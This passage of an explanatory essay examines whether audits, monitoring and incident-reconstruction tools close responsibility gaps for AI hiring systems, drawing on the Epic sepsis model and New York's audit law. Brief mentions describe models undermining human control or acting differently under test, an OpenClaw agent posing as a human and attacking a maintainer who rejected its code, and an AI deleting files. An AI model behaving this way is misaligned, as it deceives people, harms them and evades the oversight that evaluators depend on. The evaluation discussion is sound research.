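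OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, with access limited to what that work covers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are well chosen but that the scheme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than what he promised. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its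 work, as it reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers can tell whether the assessors looked for a problem and did not find it, or had no chance to look for it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but less sense for bias in a hiring system already in use, because applicants would keep losing jobs during the delay without knowing why.

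Assessors with better access still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies too early, because the companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Auditors of hiring systems are better off, because with the right data they can check a developer's claim of an impact ratio of at least 0.80, though that claim leaves out most of what April would want to know.

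## How far does auditing narrow the gap, and why does some of it remain?

An audit affects who is to blame for April's rejection because it changes what people know, and what they should know, about the system. A developer that submits paired applications and sees that certain postcodes count against Black applicants can no longer say it didn't know. A developer that could have run the test but didn't is in the same position as John, who threw away the booklet about the treadmill. The audit also leaves a record of who approved the launch and what that person had read.

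Kroll (2018) goes further in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* and argues that no software is wholly beyond understanding. Even if nobody can read a neural network's weights, people decided what the network was for and how well it had to work before they would use it. An investigator can ask who made those decisions and which alternatives they rejected. Anyone with access can also study how the system responds to different inputs. Kroll imagines a lending model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because good clothes tend to go with a good income. Dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model, and can do so without examining its weights. A reviewer should also reject a model that picks managers by postcode.

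On this view, a company that says it cannot understand its own system has chosen to use a system it cannot defend. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice, and complains that describing a system's effects as unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. That is a good reply to Matthias, who moved quickly from the fact that a system's weights are unreadable to the conclusion that control over it is lost. But Kroll accepts that audits cannot guarantee to uncover how a system works, and that nobody should demand perfect foresight from engineers. He compares engineers to doctors, who cannot foresee every outcome either, and whom we punish when they fall below a standard of care. We don't punish a doctor who meets that standard and loses the patient anyway, so if developers are like doctors, there will be some harms for which no one is to blame.

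### Four ways the audit could have gone

Suppose nobody audited April's system, though a few paired applications would have exposed the effect of her postcode. The developer is then indirectly to blame for her rejection, because its ignorance results from skipping an obvious test. The managers at Herbert's company are also indirectly to blame if they bought the system without asking for any test results. They can't excuse themselves by saying that their competitors don't ask either. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on how the law might trace fault in AI systems, cites the duty of tugboat operators to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the custom of their industry. The paper uses the comparison to argue that companies must act on the risk assessments they have, but it applies equally to an inexpensive and familiar test that nobody ran.

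Suppose that an internal auditor found that the system ranked Black women too low, and the developer's leaders launched it anyway. Blame is clearest in this case. The leaders knew what the system would do to people like April and could have stopped it, which is worse than never having checked. The auditor who reported the problem is not to blame, at least if she had no power to block the launch. Whether Herbert's company shares the blame depends on whether its managers saw the report, or would have seen it if they had asked. The report may be used in court, because *Operational Agency* notes that American product liability law already treats a company's internal safety documents as possible evidence of what it knew or could foresee.

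Where nobody expects an audit, developers have a real reason to avoid one, because it could create evidence against them. Avoiding it is no safer if people also blame developers for not looking. Evidence also has no effect unless someone acts on it. Kroll warns that a system can stay effectively opaque even when all the necessary data are available, because the people with the authority to act on the data don't.

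The best outcome is that the audit finds the bias and the developer fixes it. The developer removes the postcodes, retrains the model and tests it again, and April comes third and gets an interview. Nobody has wronged her, so there is nothing to blame anyone for. Preventing harm in this way is the main purpose of auditing, but a debate about blame can easily overlook it because it starts from victims. But if the developer deletes the postcodes without retesting the model, and the model gets the same information from applicants' hobbies and universities, the developer is as much to blame as if it had never run any tests.

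In the remaining outcome, a careful audit passes the system and April is wronged anyway. The philosopher Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, describes such a case in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* The developers test their hiring system for discrimination and find none. The employer uses it because a trusted independent organisation has certified that it is free of bias. But the system is still biased in rare cases, through a combination of race and gender. Of the four outcomes, only this one leaves a responsibility gap, because none of these people knew that the system would treat April unfairly, and none of them is at fault for not knowing.

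Suppose a hiring system would wrongly reject 100 people a year without an audit, and a careful audit would catch the causes of 90 of those rejections. Before anyone knew how to test for this kind of bias, there might have been no one to blame for any of the 100. Once good tests exist and people expect developers to use them, the responsibility gap closes for the 90, because the developer either prevents those rejections by running the tests or is to blame for them. The other ten people are wrongly rejected even if the developer does everything right, and no one is to blame for those rejections.

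So the gap shrinks from 100 cases to ten because people expect an audit, whether or not this developer carries one out. Carrying it out prevents 90 of the wrongs, and nobody is to blame for the ten that remain. An applicant who suffers discrimination from a well-audited system is therefore less likely to find someone to blame than one who suffers it from a badly audited system.

A careless developer could argue that its carelessness made no difference to the ten, because they would have lost their jobs even if it had run every test. This argument has some force. If John's booklet had been about something other than the treadmill, throwing it away would not explain why he didn't know. But the developer still took a reckless risk with all 100 applicants, and many people would blame it for whatever resulted.

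### Why there may be no one at fault

Baum and colleagues, who write about testing and accreditation rather than audits, argue that a gap remains by ruling out each party who might be responsible. When a decision is fully automated, no one is directly responsible for it, so people can be blamed only for an earlier fault. But the developer, the accrediting agency and the employer may all have taken proper care and still have missed a rare problem, which may not show in the overall statistics.

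This argument is about what can happen. Baum and colleagues think it probably happens often, but they give reasons rather than a count of cases. The argument also depends on people's ignorance, so it fails if someone should have known.

Baum and colleagues' other argument, about the least biased hiring system that anyone could build, does not depend on ignorance. The developers can't remove the system's few unfair decisions without making its overall performance worse, so they have done nothing wrong by releasing it, and nobody can blame them for the errors.

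The two arguments clear people of blame in different ways. If John mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, he has an excuse, because he did something bad but couldn't have known. The developers of the best possible system have a justification, because what they did was right even though they knew someone would suffer for it. Predicting the harm doesn't undermine a justification as it would an excuse. This makes the argument from the best system more powerful, but that argument needs much stronger assumptions.

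A system can be the best on the market, or the best its developer could afford to make, and still fall far short of "the best that anyone could build". An audit that compares one system with a fixed threshold, such as an impact ratio of 0.80, provides no evidence about whether the system meets that standard. To support the claim that it does, the auditors would have to compare the system with its rivals, with other designs the developer could have tried, and with human managers like Herbert.

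The software is also only part of how a company hires people. Herbert's company could use the best ranking model available and still reject applicants automatically, with no way for them to ask for a review. If a cheap review would have saved April's application, whoever decided not to have one is at fault, however good the model is.

A system that makes the fewest errors overall may concentrate them on people who already face more discrimination than most applicants, as it does in Baum and colleagues' own example. Someone could reasonably prefer a system that makes slightly more errors but spreads them more evenly. Kroll rejects a "best-effort" standard for software and thinks people can judge systems on an absolute scale, which suggests that even the least biased hiring system in existence might be too biased to use. Employers can always hire without such a system. But where the alternative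 is a more biased manager, the argument from the best system seems right, although few real developers will be able to show that this is the case.

### The certificate as an excuse

As an unwelcome side effect, accreditation can excuse a person who relies on a biased system. Baum and colleagues describe a variant of April's case in which the system only makes recommendations and Herbert makes the final decision. He follows its recommendation to reject April, which turns out to have come from a bias against Black women. Because the system is accredited, Herbert was justified in believing that it had no such bias, so he is not to blame for failing to notice it. Without the accreditation, a sensible manager would have asked questions before trusting the system, and Herbert would have been at fault for not asking them.

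The certificate therefore makes it less likely that the system will wrong April, and also less likely that anyone at the company will be to blame if it does. April can blame the certifier instead if the certifier was careless, but if the certifier was careful too, no one is to blame.

Audits can also protect developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which considers the legal position of people whose AI agents commit crimes, notes that industry standards are emerging for risk analysis, third-party audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A developer accused of recklessness could argue in its defence that it followed such a standard. This is appropriate if the standard is good, but a weak one will excuse people who should have done more.

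The strength of the excuse depends on what the certificate covers. If the auditors only compared men with women, the certificate doesn't justify Herbert in believing that the system treats Black women fairly. If they only tested the system on applications for warehouse jobs, it doesn't justify him in using the system to choose managers. The certificate can also go out of date, since the applicants and the jobs may change while the model stays the same. Even a good certificate stops being an excuse when there is evidence against it. If Herbert notices that the system keeps ranking Black women last, he has to look into it, whatever the auditors found a year earlier.

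### Knowing that some applicants will be wronged

The most serious objection to the argument from ignorance is that developers are not really ignorant. They know that no audit is perfect. Suppose that their system still wrongs one applicant in 10,000 after a careful audit, and that 100,000 people apply for jobs through it. They may not know the exact rate, but they would be foolish to assume that it was zero. At this rate they should expect about ten victims. If the errors are independent, the chance that there will be no victims at all is

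(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. The developers can't know that April will be one of the unlucky ones. But someone who drops bricks from a roof into a crowd doesn't know whom they will hit either, and no one would accept that as an excuse.

American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, takes a similar approach. In one case discussed in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), a worker was cleaning a machine with gasoline near an open flame when a rat caught fire and ignited the fumes. The employer was liable because a fire was foreseeable, even though no one could have predicted that a rat would start it. The paper argues that people who deploy AI models known to behave erratically should likewise treat erratic behaviour as a foreseeable risk, and either take reasonable precautions or not deploy them.

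Baum and colleagues assume that a person can be to blame for a particular output only if they could have foreseen it, but they give little argument for requiring such specific foresight. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, very few developers of hiring systems can plead ignorance.

But a person can foresee a risk without being at fault for taking it. Everyone who drives knows that drivers sometimes kill people. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) compares a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The drunk driver is to blame because he exposed other people to an unacceptable risk, but the sober driver was neither negligent nor reckless, so she is not to blame, however terrible the accident. The person dropping bricks has no good reason to do so, and the victim's unpredictability is therefore no excuse. Blame depends on whether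 the risk was justified, and an audit cannot settle that, although it can help estimate how large the risk is.

One legal formula tries to answer the question with arithmetic. A person is negligent if

P × L > B

where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. Suppose that one employer's use of a hiring system has a 10% chance each year of wrongly costing somebody a job worth $100,000 to them. The expected loss is $10,000. If the only test that would prevent it costs $50,000, the employer isn't negligent for doing without it. But a developer that sells the system to 200 such employers is responsible for an expected loss of $2 million a year, and for the developer it would be negligent to skip the test. What counts as a careful audit therefore depends on how widely the developer sells its product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that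 scholars disagree about this way of defining negligence, and it is easy to see why in April's case. The formula puts a price on being rejected because of one's race, and it takes no account of who bears the risk and who benefits from it.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, defends a stricter test. Porter thinks that handing a task to an autonomous system is like sending a human delegate. The people who authorised the delegate are open to moral criticism for what it does, as if they had done it themselves, even when they could not have foreseen or prevented it. They include the people who use the system and also the developers and regulators who made it fit for use. This doesn't yet mean that they are to blame. To avoid blame for an unforeseen harm, they must meet three conditions:

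1. They were not negligent.
2. When they assessed the risk, they considered moral questions, such as whether it fell fairly on different people, as well as how likely and how severe the harm was.
3. Their purpose in using the system was good enough to justify the risk.

The last condition matters most. In Porter's example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car. The car is slow to detect a child in the dappled light under some trees, and injures the child. Jacinta does not clearly fall below any standard of care, but if she is using the car only for convenience, or because she enjoys new technology, she fails the last condition.

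Herbert's company would also fail the test if it had automated its hiring simply to save money, even if it had audited the system carefully. April could then blame its managers, and there would be no gap. If the company had instead adopted the system because its managers were biased, and had checked that the system was less biased than they were, it would pass the test and nobody would be to blame.

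Porter admits that the test is demanding. It may be too demanding for driving, since most people don't blame a careful driver for an accident just because the trip was unimportant. Porter would presumably reply that a self-driving car imposes a different kind of risk, because there may be no one who can control it at the critical moment. The test is more plausible for hiring. Most people at risk from traffic also benefit from it, but job applicants get nothing from the money an employer saves by not reading their applications. Saving money alone seems a poor reason to expose them to a risk of discrimination.

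The objection therefore succeeds in part. The people who built, approved and bought the system are responsible for deciding to expose applicants to a known risk, and they ought to be able to defend that decision to April. If they can't, she can blame them for her rejection, just as the family of someone killed by a drunk driver can blame the driver for the death as well as the drinking. But if they can defend it, because the system was the fairest option and they took proper care, no one is to blame for the discrimination against her, although those who made the decision may still owe her an answer.

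### Whether a blameless wrong is a gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would accept almost all of this and still deny that there is a gap. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which it is fitting to blame someone for what a machine did but impossible to blame any human for it. They think this is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do the impossible. So either somebody is to blame, usually for an earlier mistake, or what happened was an accident. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* that any blame belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

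The argument works against their definition, but not against a weaker one requiring only that someone seem to be to blame. Many people would feel that somebody must be to blame for what happened to April, whether or not they are right. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that this feeling comes from imagining a human in the machine's place, and suggest imagining a young child instead, since nobody blames young children. But if a company let a young child choose its managers, people would blame whoever put the child in charge. The comparison therefore supports blaming the people behind the system, which is where Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say we should look.

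They also suggest that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. We forgive some failings in people because they are part of being human, but a machine need not share them, and engineers who can remove one have less excuse for leaving it in. On this view, it isn't enough for an audit to show that a hiring system is no more biased than Herbert.

### Hiding behind the system

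Companies have an interest in persuading people that nobody is to blame. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone uses a technology or process to obscure their own responsibility. They take the idea from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with a legitimate business's revenue.

Their first example involves no computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face the anger of the people who teach it. So he hands the decision to a committee, having filled it with people he knows will vote for abolition. When the teachers complain, he tells them it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues define laundering by five conditions, which fit Herbert's company if it responds to April in a certain way:

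1. The company is morally responsible for how it hires.
2. It gives the system a part in causing hiring decisions.
3. It describes the system as having morally relevant qualities, for example by calling it neutral or pointing to its certificate.
4. In this way it obscures how much it had to do with the result itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of why it rejected her.

Delegating a decision is not in itself laundering. If the head of department had set up the same committee because he believed in democratic government, he would owe his colleagues an explanation for doing so and could give an honest one. Herbert's company can likewise tell April that it chose to automate its hiring, explain why, and admit what the audit did not cover.

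Rubel and colleagues point out that talk of responsibility gaps can itself be a way of laundering. They take up Matthias's example of a toy robot that learns to find its way around a home and injures a child. Suppose the manufacturer never properly tested whether the toy could knock a child over. If it then says the learning process was opaque and nobody could have foreseen the injury, it is using the idea of a gap to hide its own carelessness. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company claims there is a gap. It doesn't show that the claim is always false, and Rubel and colleagues leave that question open, but a company that makes the claim should have to produce the audit that supports it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that people who deliberately set up a machine to escape blame are indirectly to blame for what it does, because they planned to escape it.

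Misleading audits can help a company launder its agency. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a program called EVAAS to decide which teachers were ineffective and should lose their jobs. The district defended EVAAS by saying that it reliably measured students' progress. Rubel and colleagues explain that even if this was true, it was mostly irrelevant, because students' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it. According to the American Statistical Association, most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on the test scores that such programs use. An employer would do something similar if it answered April's complaint about race by saying that its system had passed a test comparing men with women.

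Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with a decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also had to support their sentences with reasons that did not depend on the program. These limits kept the responsibility with the judge. But a judge could still let the score influence a sentence and think of independent reasons afterwards, which Rubel and colleagues admit may have happened in that case.

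Laundering works only if people are willing to blame the machine, and some people are. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for harms involving generative AI. Of 190 participants, 69 (about 36%) assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. They did so more often in the two cases where the company deploying the system had helped to cause the harm (about 40% and 37% of responses) than in the two where it had not (16% and 10%). This is a little worrying, because in those first two cases the company has its own fault to hide. But blaming the machine did not always mean excusing the company. One participant blamed an AI system for deleting files, but added that it could do this only if the company's settings allowed it.

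Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think better audits cannot fix the underlying problem. Drawing on earlier research and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they argue that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible, and that some organisations benefit from keeping it that way. They developed a list of 20 warning signs from their findings and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent using a human identity attacked a software project's maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody could work out who was running the agent.

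The interviews are better evidence of what professionals think goes wrong than of what cannot be fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing an arrangement can make accountability possible again. In their OpenClaw example, someone set the agent running but the maintainer could not find out who, which does not show that nobody was to blame. A record of who launched the agent would have helped the maintainer more than further testing, which would not have identified that person.

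## Which failures can a careful audit miss?

Even careful auditors can miss the kind of bias that lost April the job. They may miss a failure because it is rare or affects only a small group, because conditions change after the tests, or because the tests were unlike real use. They can often identify these limits beforehand.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

If auditors put 3,000 independent test applications through the hiring system and find no unfair rankings, the system may still produce some in use. A system that fails on average once in every 2,000 applications would pass this test about 22% of the time.

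To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, statisticians ask how large the rate p could be before a clean run of n tests would become very unlikely, which usually means a probability below 5%. They solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n the answer is close to p = 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If 200,000 people then apply for jobs through the system, the audit is still compatible with about 200 errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to doctors at a time when surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication.

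The true failure rate may be zero, because the tests only rule out rates above the bound. The bound falls slowly as clean tests are added. To lower it to one failure in 200,000, the auditors would need about 600,000 clean tests, three times the number of real applications. The tests also have to be independent. If the auditors write 30 applications and make 100 small variations of each, they learn little about applicants who differ from those 30.

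The mismatch is far worse for general-purpose language models. Developers typically evaluate them on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the models process billions a day once in use. Rare failures can therefore appear for the first time after release, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A clean test run is good evidence about common failures but very little evidence about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly 520 tests without a failure favor the lower of two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, that result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely.

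Kaur also shows that testing for suspected failures can be much more efficient than running more random tests. If a test provokes a failure in 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean result from it is about as strong evidence as 4,400 clean random tests for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The auditors of April's system could design such a test if they suspected that the system marked down Black women from certain postcodes. But they can't target a combination of details that nobody has thought of, and the blameless failures that Baum and colleagues describe come from such combinations.

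*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that software should process documents automatically only if the upper bound on its error rate is below a limit that the people in charge have chosen. Meeting a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without an error. If Herbert's company adopted this rule for hiring, its managers would have to decide how many wrongful rejections they would tolerate, and April could ask them to defend the number.

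### Forty women in a sample of a thousand

A sample can be large enough to judge a system overall and still be too small to reveal bias against a particular group. In the earlier example, the system shortlisted 170 of 1,000 women, which was enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Suppose that 40 of these women belong to one subgroup, such as Black women over 50, and that the system shortlisted two of them. At the overall rate of 17%, it should have shortlisted about seven. The probability of two or fewer is

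0.83^40 + 40 × 0.17 × 0.83^39 + 780 × 0.17² × 0.83^38 ≈ 0.024

If the true rate for these women were 17%, about one sample in 41 would show a result this low. An auditor who had set out to check only this subgroup would have good reason to investigate.

Auditors often don't know in advance which subgroup to check, though. Two sexes, five racial categories, five age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 100 combinations. If the auditors test all of them at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about five false alarms even if the system is perfectly fair. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The result for the 40 women is far above that. Even if the system had rejected all 40, the probability would have been 0.00058, so no result for this group could have fallen below the corrected threshold.

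With this correction, the auditors could not detect discrimination against these women however extreme it was. Without it, they would waste time on false alarms, but that may be the smaller problem. They can treat a low result as a reason to test further, using paired applications or a new sample. If the system shortlisted 20 out of 400 women from the subgroup, the same 5% rate, the probability of a result that low arising by chance would be less than one in a billion. But the auditors would need about 10,000 women's applications to find 400 from the subgroup. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a similar data requirement for checking calibration, which is whether a system is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Checking it for a group that makes up 5% of the population takes 20 times as much data as checking it for everyone.

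Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a few groups before they look at the results. Researchers have known for years that automated systems can do badly on Black women in particular, so auditors who leave them out can't attribute the failures they miss to statistical limits.

These calculations require knowing who belongs to the group. Applicants may prefer not to state their race, and some employers don't ask. Hospital records can also be incomplete. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model at four US health systems, one of which had no record of the patient's race for 8% of visits. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 women would include 80 whose race is unknown, twice as many as in the subgroup. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race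 or ethnicity, but they considered each characteristic separately, which can easily miss a problem that affects only Black women.

### A sepsis model in use

The software that Wong and colleagues checked warns hospital staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. More than half of US hospitals use products from its maker, Epic Systems. Epic released the first version of the software in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

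In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how Epic's sepsis model had performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

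The model was less accurate than claimed mainly because of how Epic had defined sepsis, not because its performance had declined since its release. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them, but hospitals needed warnings about the cases that clinicians might miss. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients.

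Conditions changed in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

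The model had not changed, but the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so many of the extra ones may have been correct. Even so, an audit in 2019 could not have prepared the nurses for the increase.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 visits, this version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the original at every site. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another site's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. Even with a threshold chosen for each site, most of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

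More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the critical study. Not all of them were necessarily careless, because the model works much better in some places than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations with results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. But a hospital that kept the original version without checking it on its own patients can't claim it had no warning.

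A hiring system can have similar problems. The auditors' test applications may be complete and tidy, while real ones have gaps, foreign qualifications or layouts that the software misreads. A system built on a recent general-purpose model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Applicants change after the audit too. If many start using the same writing tools, for example, the system may give more weight to whatever still distinguishes them, such as their university.

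Wang suggests estimating how long an audit stays valid by dividing the tolerable error by the rate at which the system drifts. If a company can accept a calibration error of four percentage points, and the error starts at zero and grows by one point every three months, the audit expires after a year. But the company can't learn the rate of drift from the audit, so it has to keep measuring after the system is in use.

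### What monitoring adds

Many organisations do little monitoring. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts on medical AI. Nearly all knew that models can deteriorate, but monitoring was improvised and often nobody's job. One expert described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to remark that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suspect that some institutions prefer not to know, because they may escape liability for harms they were unaware of.

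The interviews can't show how common this is. But when managers know a system is likely to deteriorate and don't ask anyone to check it, they are at fault, so there is no responsibility gap.

Monitoring is harder once people stop reading the cases themselves. When radiologists read every chest X-ray, colleagues can compare their reports and find mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that these comparisons are no longer possible if software handles the normal images alone, and suggests that radiologists should re-read a random selection. Herbert could do the same with rejected applications. If one in every 1,000 rejections is wrong and he reads 500 of them each month, he has about a 39% chance of reading at least one wrongful rejection in the first month, and more than 99% over a year. This gives regular checks an advantage over a single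 audit, provided he recognises the mistake when he sees it.

He may have little evidence to work with. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that people can monitor a model's inputs without noticing a change that matters, while monitoring its outcomes requires them to know the right answers. An employer sees how well the people it hired do their jobs but never finds out how well April would have done. The system's mistakes about rejected applicants therefore don't show up in the company's results.

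The system's own influence can also distort the results. A sepsis alert may prompt a clinician to order tests and antibiotics, which then count towards a diagnosis of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2026 study, although the rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived.

Complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring because a rejected job applicant can't see how the system ranked other people. A company therefore needs to decide in advance what it will look for and what will make it act. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments set thresholds at which staff must investigate a model or suspend it.

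Monitoring also affects who is to blame, because it changes what people know over time. If April is the first Black woman whom the system wrongly ranks last, perhaps nobody could have known. If she is the fiftieth, someone at the company should have noticed the pattern and stopped using the system. So monitoring can close the gap for later victims, but it doesn't help the first ones unless the company reopens their applications.

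### Reconstructing a single incident

Monitoring looks for patterns, whereas April wants to know what happened to her own application. Researchers have begun to build tools that investigate single incidents. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe one for groups of robots and AI agents, such as those that might run a warehouse. Every participant, including any human supervisor, signs each message it sends and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The tool seals the record so that anyone can detect later changes. After an accident, the investigation works like this:

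1. The operator specifies the outcome to investigate, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.
2. Audita follows the citations backwards to collect every message that might have contributed.
3. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a machine that was locked.
4. It reruns the incident without particular commands, or with a missing command added, to see whether the outcome would have been different.
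5. For each participant, it reports whether they had a duty, whether they breached it and whether they helped to cause the outcome, along with how much harm resulted.

Audita also grades each cause. The usual formula for a degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before this cause made a difference. Suppose two robots each push a crate hard enough to topple it. Removing one push makes no difference unless the other is removed too, so k is 1 and each robot gets a grade of 1/2. If the crate falls only when both robots push, removing either push keeps it upright, so k is 0 and each robot gets a grade of 1. The grades need not add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the blame.

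In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a similar method on recommendation software, which, like April's system, chooses a short list from many candidates. They investigate why the film *Mary Poppins* was missing from one viewer's top ten. Switching off one component did not put the film on the list, and neither did switching off three others together, but switching off all four did. Across their experiments, more than 92% of the responsible components they identified made no difference when switched off alone.

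Auditors who use paired applications can miss discrimination if they change only one detail at a time. If the system can guess April's race from any one of her postcode, hobbies or university, changing just one of them may leave her in last place. The auditors could then wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

### From a cause to a culprit

Suppose a tool like Audita reruns April's application with different details and finds that she would have come third if the system had ignored her postcode. The record identifies the engineer who added postcodes to estimate commuting times. The engineer helped to cause April's rejection, but whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and what she should have checked. Li and colleagues say that their tool does not determine intent, liability or a remedy.

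Audita labels a participant culpable only if they both breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, it labelled no one culpable. Du and Chen asked language models to judge the same accidents, and the models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

But the tool checks only duties that someone has written down. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in about 70% of cases. If nobody had listed a duty to test for the combined effects of race and gender, a developer who skipped that test would appear blameless, and April could reasonably disagree. The culpable participant may also be an AI agent, and learning that it broke its rules doesn't tell April which person, if any, she should blame.

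Audita also has practical limits. Du and Chen's evidence comes from simulations, and an exact rerun requires the same model under the same settings, which a company may not have if it rents the model from someone else. The record must also be complete. If a manager told the engineer over lunch to skip further tests, Audita's verdict would not account for it. Du and Chen offer these verdicts as evidence for people and courts to consider, and don't expect them to replace human judgment.

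Even a complete record might not show who is to blame. Du and Chen prove that if participants can fulfil all their duties and still make honest mistakes, no standard applied to the record alone can both clear everyone who complied and catch everyone whose mistake caused harm. The record of April's case might show how her postcode, hobbies and university combined to put her last, and that everyone involved had run every test they could reasonably be expected to run.

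## What have legally required audits achieved?

Legally required audits have revealed less than their supporters hoped. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Most employers that researchers have checked have not published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of them were required to.

### What New York City requires

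An employer in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer can usually refuse.

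The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An audit of April's system should include a separate figure for Black women, but not for older or disabled applicants. If a tool scores people without selecting them, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for the whole sample. That can be badly misleading. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the ten highest scorers are all men, and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the required figures because employers choose their own cut-offs, which need not match the median.

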